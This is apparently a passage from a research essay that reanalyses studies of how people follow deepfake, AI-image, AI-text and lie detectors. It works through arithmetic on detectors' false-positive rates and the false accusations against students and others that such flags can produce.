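Experiments with purpose-built detectors go back further. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021; published in a journal in January 2022) used the model that had beaten 2,115 others in a deepfake-detection competition. The study's 9,492 participants watched short videos of unknown actors, half of them deepfakes, and said how confident they were that each was fake or genuine. They then saw the model's estimate of the chance that the video was a deepfake and could change their answer.

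They did so in only 24% of cases, and they switched between "fake" and "genuine" in 12%. Among Groh and colleagues' 304 paid participants, accuracy rose from 66% to 73%. The model was right on 80% of the videos, so these participants gained about half of what they would have gained by always following it.

The low rate of switching makes people look more stubborn than they were, because they often agreed with the model already. If the model's mistakes and the viewers' mistakes had been unrelated, the two would have disagreed in about

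$$(0.66 \times 0.20) + (0.34 \times 0.80) \approx 0.40$$

or 40% of cases. Switching in 12% would then mean siding with the model in about three disagreements out of ten. The true rate may be somewhat higher, since this calculation counts the model's undecided predictions as mistakes.

Students in Osaka changed their answers far more often than participants in the video experiment, in 81% to 89% of rounds with ChatGPT. Part of the difference comes from the task. Two estimates of a percentage rarely match, so there is usually room to adjust, but someone who is already sure that a video is fake has no reason to change their answer when a detector agrees. The video experiment also took place around the end of 2020, when few people had used an AI system for advice of this kind.

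Groh and colleagues could easily have tested human advice too. They averaged people's first answers for each video, and these crowd verdicts were right on 76% of videos for the recruited participants and 80% for visitors to their website, about as often as the model. But they didn't show anyone these verdicts as advice, so their experiment measures how far people follow a detector but not whether they would have followed other people more.

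*Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes another response to people's limited use of good advice. It reanalyses data from the video experiment and argues for combining human and AI judgments made independently, instead of showing people the AI's prediction first and relying on them to weigh it.

How a detector presents its verdict can also change how often people follow it. In *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, Josephs, Fosco and Oliva adapted the same procedure in 2024 for 298 people. Some read that "our model" estimated a video to be real or fake. Others saw the video again, with the flaws in any fake exaggerated until the face rippled and warped. Both versions were always correct.

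People changed their answers more often after seeing the distorted faces than after reading the text. When they did change an answer, they changed it by about the same amount in both cases. The distortion also led to more correct final answers on videos of medium and high difficulty. This fits the earlier evidence that people respond to reasons, even from software. Because the form of the advice mattered, a study comparing a detector with a fact-checker would have to present both verdicts in the same form.

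Viewers who were more confident in their first answers changed them less often (a partial correlation of −0.39), but those whose first answers were more accurate did not. Josephs and colleagues also describe an experiment by Boyd and colleagues in which people using a detector that was 90% accurate were only 63% accurate themselves. If overconfidence is part of the reason people don't follow detectors more often, it would limit deference to human fact-checkers too.

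### Which adviser deserves more weight

How much people should defer to detection software depends on the medium. In *Is this real?*, an algorithm recognised AI-made pictures of faces very accurately, while people did no better than chance. For videos, people were more accurate than the algorithm tested, possibly because movement gave them extra clues.

The accuracy of deepfake speech detectors can vary widely. *Warning* reports how well people and detectors distinguished deepfake speech from genuine recordings. Its measure can be read as the chance that a randomly chosen fake is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine clip, so guessing would score 50%. Individual listeners scored about 75%, and averaging many listeners' answers raised this to about 95%. Detectors scored 100% on the kind of recordings they were trained on but only 25% on unfamiliar recordings, where they usually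 rated the genuine clip as more suspicious than the fake.

Advice labeled only "detection software" could therefore be nearly perfect or worse than a coin toss. Viewers who give every detector the same weight will rely far too little on accurate ones and far too much on inaccurate ones. Human advice varies too, but in the speech study a crowd of listeners was almost as reliable as a detector at its best.

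None of these experiments compared a dedicated detector with professional fact-checkers, and Fu and Hanaki leave specialised detectors to future studies. The nearest comparison is a UK opinion survey, *Behind the Deepfake* (2024), which asked people who or what they trusted to detect deepfakes reliably. Fact-checking organisations came first at 54.4%, followed by scientific experts at 46.3% and AI-based technologies at 36.9%.

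Survey respondents favored experts over AI, which is consistent with the tentative results of the 2025 Osaka sessions. But stated trust predicted deference poorly in the Singapore experiment, so the survey can't show whose verdict on a video respondents would follow. Some respondents who chose fact-checkers may also have assumed that the fact-checkers would use detection software on the video.

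## Whether people follow a detector that is wrong or that accuses someone

A picture like the one of Tyson is harder for a detector to judge than a file fresh from an image generator, because people may have cropped, compressed or edited it as it spread on social media. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *WildAIGC-Bench*, tested 24 detectors on 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. They counted an image as AI-made only if reviewers had evidence, such as the creator's admission or the original photograph.

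### How often a flag is wrong

Ten of the detectors were conventional image classifiers. Six were multimodal models (language models that also accept images) trained specifically for detection, and eight were general-purpose multimodal models like those behind popular chatbots. On average, the classifiers caught 28% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 12% of the photographs. The general-purpose models caught 52% and wrongly flagged 6%.

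A viewer can't tell from either rate how likely a flag is to be right, because that also depends on how common AI-made posts are. If 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-made, a detector that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900 is right about 945 posts, but a third of its 135 flags are wrong. If only 10 were AI-made and the detector's error rates stayed the same, about 85% of its flags would be wrong.

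The table applies this calculation to Yu and colleagues' results, again assuming that 100 of 1,000 posts are AI-made:

| Detector | AI-made posts caught (of 100) | Human-made posts flagged (of 900) | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90 | 45 | 33% |
| Average classifier | 28 | 104 | 79% |
| Average specialist multimodal model | 39 | 160 | 81% |
| Average general-purpose model | 52 | 50 | 49% |
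| Best overall (Gemini-3.8-Flash) | 60 | 14 | 19% |

Someone who believed every flag from a typical classifier in this test would therefore be wrong roughly four times out of five. Commercial products may do better, since the classifiers were research models. The classifiers had done better on older image collections. One averaged 95% accuracy on those but 61% in this test, with AI images and photographs weighted equally. The general-purpose models may have had an advantage, because their training data could have included some of the images or the fact-checks about them.

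Asking a second detector is of limited help because detectors often miss the same AI images. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the 24 detectors gave the label "real". Small edits were especially hard to detect. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. No detector both flagged the edited version and labeled the original real.

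A detector that rarely flags human writing can still miss much AI-rewritten text. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on 5,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT existed, and it wrongly flagged one. When language models rewrote such abstracts, the share Pangram missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Meta's Muse-Glimmer.

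If Muse-Glimmer had rewritten 100 of 1,000 abstracts, Pangram would correctly flag about 20 of those 100, and fewer than one flag in 100 would be wrong. A reader should defer to such a flag almost completely, but learns very little when an abstract isn't flagged.

Detectors may be less accurate for other writers. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues gave seven detectors 91 essays by non-native English speakers. Of these essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven. Newer products seem much better. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of 200 human-written texts, although this result is still compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%. But *Style as a Confound* (2026) reports that professional editing made some types of detector more likely to flag human academic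 writing.

The number of false flags also depends on what people count as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero rarely labelled essays from before ChatGPT as "AI", but its false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts. Using many detectors raises the number too. Nakajima and Mizuno trained 23 detectors that each flagged about 1% of human-written abstracts, but 11.9% of the abstracts were flagged by at least one. A suspicious reader who keeps trying detectors until one flags the text could make far more false accusations than any single product's error rate suggests.

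### Following a detector that is right half the time

Wrong AI verdicts misled participants in Lu and colleagues' experiments on health headlines, and ChatGPT's mistakes reduced belief in true headlines in DeVerna and colleagues' study. Those verdicts were about whether claims were true, whereas *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested how people respond to wrong verdicts about whether a picture is AI-made.

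A study from the summer of 2024 analysed the answers of 390 people in the United States who judged pictures of faces, half of them AI-made. Each participant saw 32 pictures with verdicts from one supposed detector and 32 with verdicts from another. They read that one detector wrongly flagged 30% of real pictures and the other only 3%. In fact, neither detector existed, and both sets of verdicts were right exactly half the time. Before starting, half of the participants read two stories about harm from deepfakes.

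| Participants | Verdict shown | Followed it when the stated false positive rate was 30% | Followed it when the stated rate was 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read no stories | Synthetic | 53% | 59% |
| Read no stories | Real | 74% | 67% |
| Read the stories | Synthetic | 63% | 57% |
| Read the stories | Real | 72% | 70% |

Averaged over both groups, participants followed 58% of the "synthetic" verdicts from each detector, so the stated error rate made no overall difference to how often they followed them. It should have made a large difference, because if both detectors had caught 90% of the AI-made faces, a "synthetic" verdict would have been right 75% of the time at a false positive rate of 30%, and 97% of the time at a rate of 3%.

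Participants who hadn't read the stories did follow flags more when the stated error rate was low. They were also more willing to believe a "real" verdict from the detector with more false positives. Zhou and colleagues suggest that these participants expected a detector that flags too much to miss fewer fakes. That would be sensible, because lowering a detector's threshold makes it flag more real stories and miss fewer fakes.

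Participants who had read the stories followed flags more when the stated error rate was high. Zhou and colleagues think people who see a greater danger may prefer too many warnings to too few. But the stories didn't raise participants' scores on a questionnaire about the risks of deepfakes, so the reason for the reversal is unclear.

Participants' trust ratings averaged 3.62 for the supposedly worse detector and 3.75 for the supposedly better one, both below the midpoint of the seven-point scale. But they called 58% of the flagged faces synthetic, compared with about 29% of the faces with a "real" verdict. Because the verdicts were unrelated to whether the faces were real, this gap shows how much the detectors influenced participants who reported low trust in them.

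Nothing in the results suggests that participants noticed how bad the detectors were. Their trust after 32 verdicts was about the same as their trust in AI in general beforehand (3.61). But Zhou and colleagues didn't ask participants how many mistakes they had spotted, or include an accurate detector for comparison. People also struggle to tell AI-made faces from real ones, so most participants couldn't recognise a wrong verdict. In Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments, participants lost confidence in a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, but social media users may never find out that a flag was wrong.

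People also follow humans who are mistaken. *The Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with more than 6,600 people in the United Kingdom, Italy and Germany. Participants rated the accuracy of true and false news posts, some with comments from other users calling the news false. These comments lowered ratings of false posts by roughly 0.1 points on a four-point scale. Mistaken comments lowered ratings of true posts by about as much, even when the post showed a news outlet's logo.

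Adding more likes, more comments or a link didn't consistently make a correction more influential. Stöckel and colleagues conclude that people treat corrective comments as warning signals and process them superficially. If people treat detector flags the same way, they could follow a wrong one without any special faith in machines. Software may still do more damage when it is wrong, as it did in the Singapore chatbot experiment.

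### When "AI-made" is an accusation

A flag on a student's essay or a photography competition entry usually implies that a particular person lied about doing the work, whereas a flag on the Tyson picture is about the picture itself, and most viewers will never know who made it. A teacher who follows a false flag may punish an honest student, who may be unable to prove who wrote the essay.

Institutions already act on such flags. Nakajima and Mizuno report that in 2026 the AI conference NeurIPS used Pangram to screen every submission to its position paper track and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Those figures imply about 970 submissions. Even if all of them were written without AI, the false positive rate from the old abstracts would produce less than one false flag, and a rate of 1% would produce about ten. Most of the flags were therefore probably right, unless position papers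 are much harder for the detector to classify than abstracts.

The company behind Turnitin, a detector common in schools and universities, says it tests its software to keep false positives below 1%. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Inconsistent’ AI detection ‘should prompt assessment rethink’*, the company also doesn't report scores below 20%, and its vice-president of AI says a detection "should serve as a kick-off to a conversation". At a rate of 1%, a university that checks 50,000 honest essays a year would wrongly flag 500 of them.

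It is hard to find out how often this happens. Education Week (2024) reported on a survey in which about 10% of US teenagers said someone had wrongly identified their work as AI-made. The figure was 20% among Black teenagers and 7% among white teenagers. Of those whose teachers had flagged their work, 79% said it had also gone through detection software. The survey doesn't show whether the software prompted the teachers' suspicions or the teachers used it to confirm them.

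*Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (2025) counted 108 Reddit posts from students complaining of false accusations of using AI. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) treats one student's account of a 96% AI score from Turnitin as a case of a confident false positive. But the evidence that the score was wrong is the student's word, and a student who had used AI would have a reason to make the same claim.

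Some teachers hardly defer to detectors. In interviews for *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), ten educators said they relied on intuition to recognise AI-written work, while only three said they used detectors. Several worried that detectors make mistakes, but intuition can also lead to false accusations, and its error rate is unknown.

### Accusations from lie-detection software

*Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing* notes that research on detectors in education has dealt more with their accuracy and fairness than with their psychological effect on teachers. Two experiments on lie-detection software offer some evidence about how people respond when a program accuses someone, though neither involved AI-made content.

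Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, analysed 373 people's judgments of short statements about past events, such as a car accident or an operation. Each participant judged ten statements, half of them lies. They saw a supposed AI model's verdict on each one, shown on a sliding scale, then gave their own answer on a similar scale. Some participants were told the model was 54% accurate and others 89%, and the verdicts they saw were right about that often.

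Participants answered on a scale from 0 (certainly a lie) to 100 (certainly true). Their answers averaged 19.40 points above the model's when it classified a statement as deceptive, and 5.25 points below when it classified one as truthful. At first sight, people seem much more willing to accept a favourable verdict than an accusation.

The model's accuracy also mattered, but less than it should have. By design, the average "lie" verdict was about 25 and the average "truth" verdict about 75, a difference of 50 points. Participants' answers differed between the two kinds of verdict by about 30 points with the better model and about 20 with the worse one. Their answers therefore shifted roughly 60% as much as the better model's verdicts and 40% as much as the worse one's, even though the worse model was barely more accurate than chance.

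Relying on their own judgment made participants less accurate when they had the better model. Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), on which guessing scores 0.5. The better model alone scored 0.90, but people using it scored 0.76. With the worse model, people scored 0.57 and the model alone scored 0.54, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants who thought they could spot lies better than the model tended to depart further from its verdicts.

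Departures grew as the model became more confident, especially when it judged a statement to be a lie. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people resist confident accusations, but extreme verdicts also leave more room to depart from them. For someone who always gives the verdict the same weight,

$$\text{departure} = (1 - \text{weight}) \times (\text{own view} - \text{verdict})$$

A hypothetical participant would rate a statement 60 on their own and always moves halfway to the verdict. They would answer 52.5 after a hesitant "lie" verdict of 45, and 32.5 after a confident one of 5. Those answers are 7.5 and 27.5 points from their respective verdicts. The confident verdict moved the participant much further towards "lie", but the larger gap makes it look as if they resisted it more.

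The same arithmetic could explain much of the difference between accusations and favourable verdicts. This participant starts 35 points from the average "lie" verdict and 15 from the average "truth" verdict. Moving halfway in each case leaves departures of 17.5 and 7.5 points, not far from the real averages of 19.40 and 5.25. People may start out inclined to believe others and give accusations as much weight as favourable verdicts.

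Loconte and colleagues also compared the size of departures regardless of direction. Departures from "lie" verdicts still grew with the model's confidence, but those from "truth" verdicts did not. When they combined both kinds of verdict, departures from the 89% accurate model did not differ significantly with confidence, even though ratings could depart further from its confident verdicts. This suggests that people followed an accurate model's confident verdicts at least as closely as its hesitant ones. The case for resistance is stronger for the 54% accurate model, whose confident verdicts it would be reasonable to doubt. To distinguish resistance from the greater possible departure, researchers would need to record people's own ratings before showing the verdict, then calculate the weight of advice.

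### People who ask for the verdict

In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (2024) had 2,040 Americans each judge one statement about someone's weekend plans. Participants knew that half of the statements were lies and that calling a statement a lie could cost its author a bonus. They earned 50 pence for a correct answer. The researchers' algorithm was right about 67% of the time, while people without it were right 46% of the time.

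Without the algorithm, people called just 19% of the statements lies. Von Schenk and colleagues showed its verdict automatically to one group of 510 people and let another group of 510 buy it for five pence. Only 31% of the second group bought it, but they were far more willing to follow an accusation:

| How people got the verdict | Followed a "true" verdict | Followed a "lie" verdict |
|---|---|---|
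| Saw it automatically | 87% | 40% |
| Chose to buy it | 94% | 85% |

Buying the verdict may have made people more committed to it, or the purchase may have picked out those who were already willing to follow software. The second explanation fits the numbers remarkably well. If 31.4% of the people who saw the verdict automatically were potential buyers who followed 84.9% of accusations, and the rest ignored the algorithm and accused as often as non-buyers did (19.7%), the rate for "lie" verdicts would be

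$$(0.314 \times 84.9) + (0.686 \times 19.7) \approx 40.2$$

per cent. The actual rate was 40.18%. So the average in that group may combine a minority who nearly always followed the algorithm with a majority who ignored it.

The buyers weren't clearly more inclined to accuse people even without the verdict. In another group, everyone who tried to buy the verdict learned that it was unavailable. They called 28% of statements lies, compared with 21% among people who hadn't tried to buy it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

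More than a third of the algorithm's accusations were false, about the same share as in the example of 135 flags. A teacher who pastes an essay into a detector resembles the buyers more than the people who saw a verdict without asking. If teachers behave like the buyers, the people who consult detectors could be those most likely to act on a false flag. Social media users don't ask for the detector labels in their feeds, so they may respond more like the people who saw a verdict without asking.

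Accusations of using AI might also be easier to believe than accusations of lying, because people have become suspicious of genuine material. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 players of an online game judged whether speech recordings were real. Players called 36% of the genuine recordings fake, up from 27% in a 2021 version, while the share of fakes they recognised barely changed. The recordings differed between versions, which may explain part of the rise, and a game about deepfakes encourages suspicion. But a listener who already doubts a genuine recording has little reason to question a detector that wrongly flags it.

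Neither lie-detection experiment compared software with a human adviser. A study of teachers in Greece did, but it concerned grades, not lies or AI use. According to PsyPost, more than 1,300 teachers graded student work that came with a deliberately wrong score, credited to either an AI system or a human colleague. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the score was too harsh, the "grading fairness gap" was 22% larger when the score was credited to AI. The gap presumably measures how far the teacher's grade remained below a fair one.

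The difference may be modest in practice. Teachers who would leave a student 5 points short of a fair grade after seeing a colleague's harsh score would leave the student about 6 points short if the same score came from AI. But a detector's false accusation could be harder for a teacher to correct than an unfair grade, because reading the essay lets the teacher check the grade but may not reveal whether AI wrote it.
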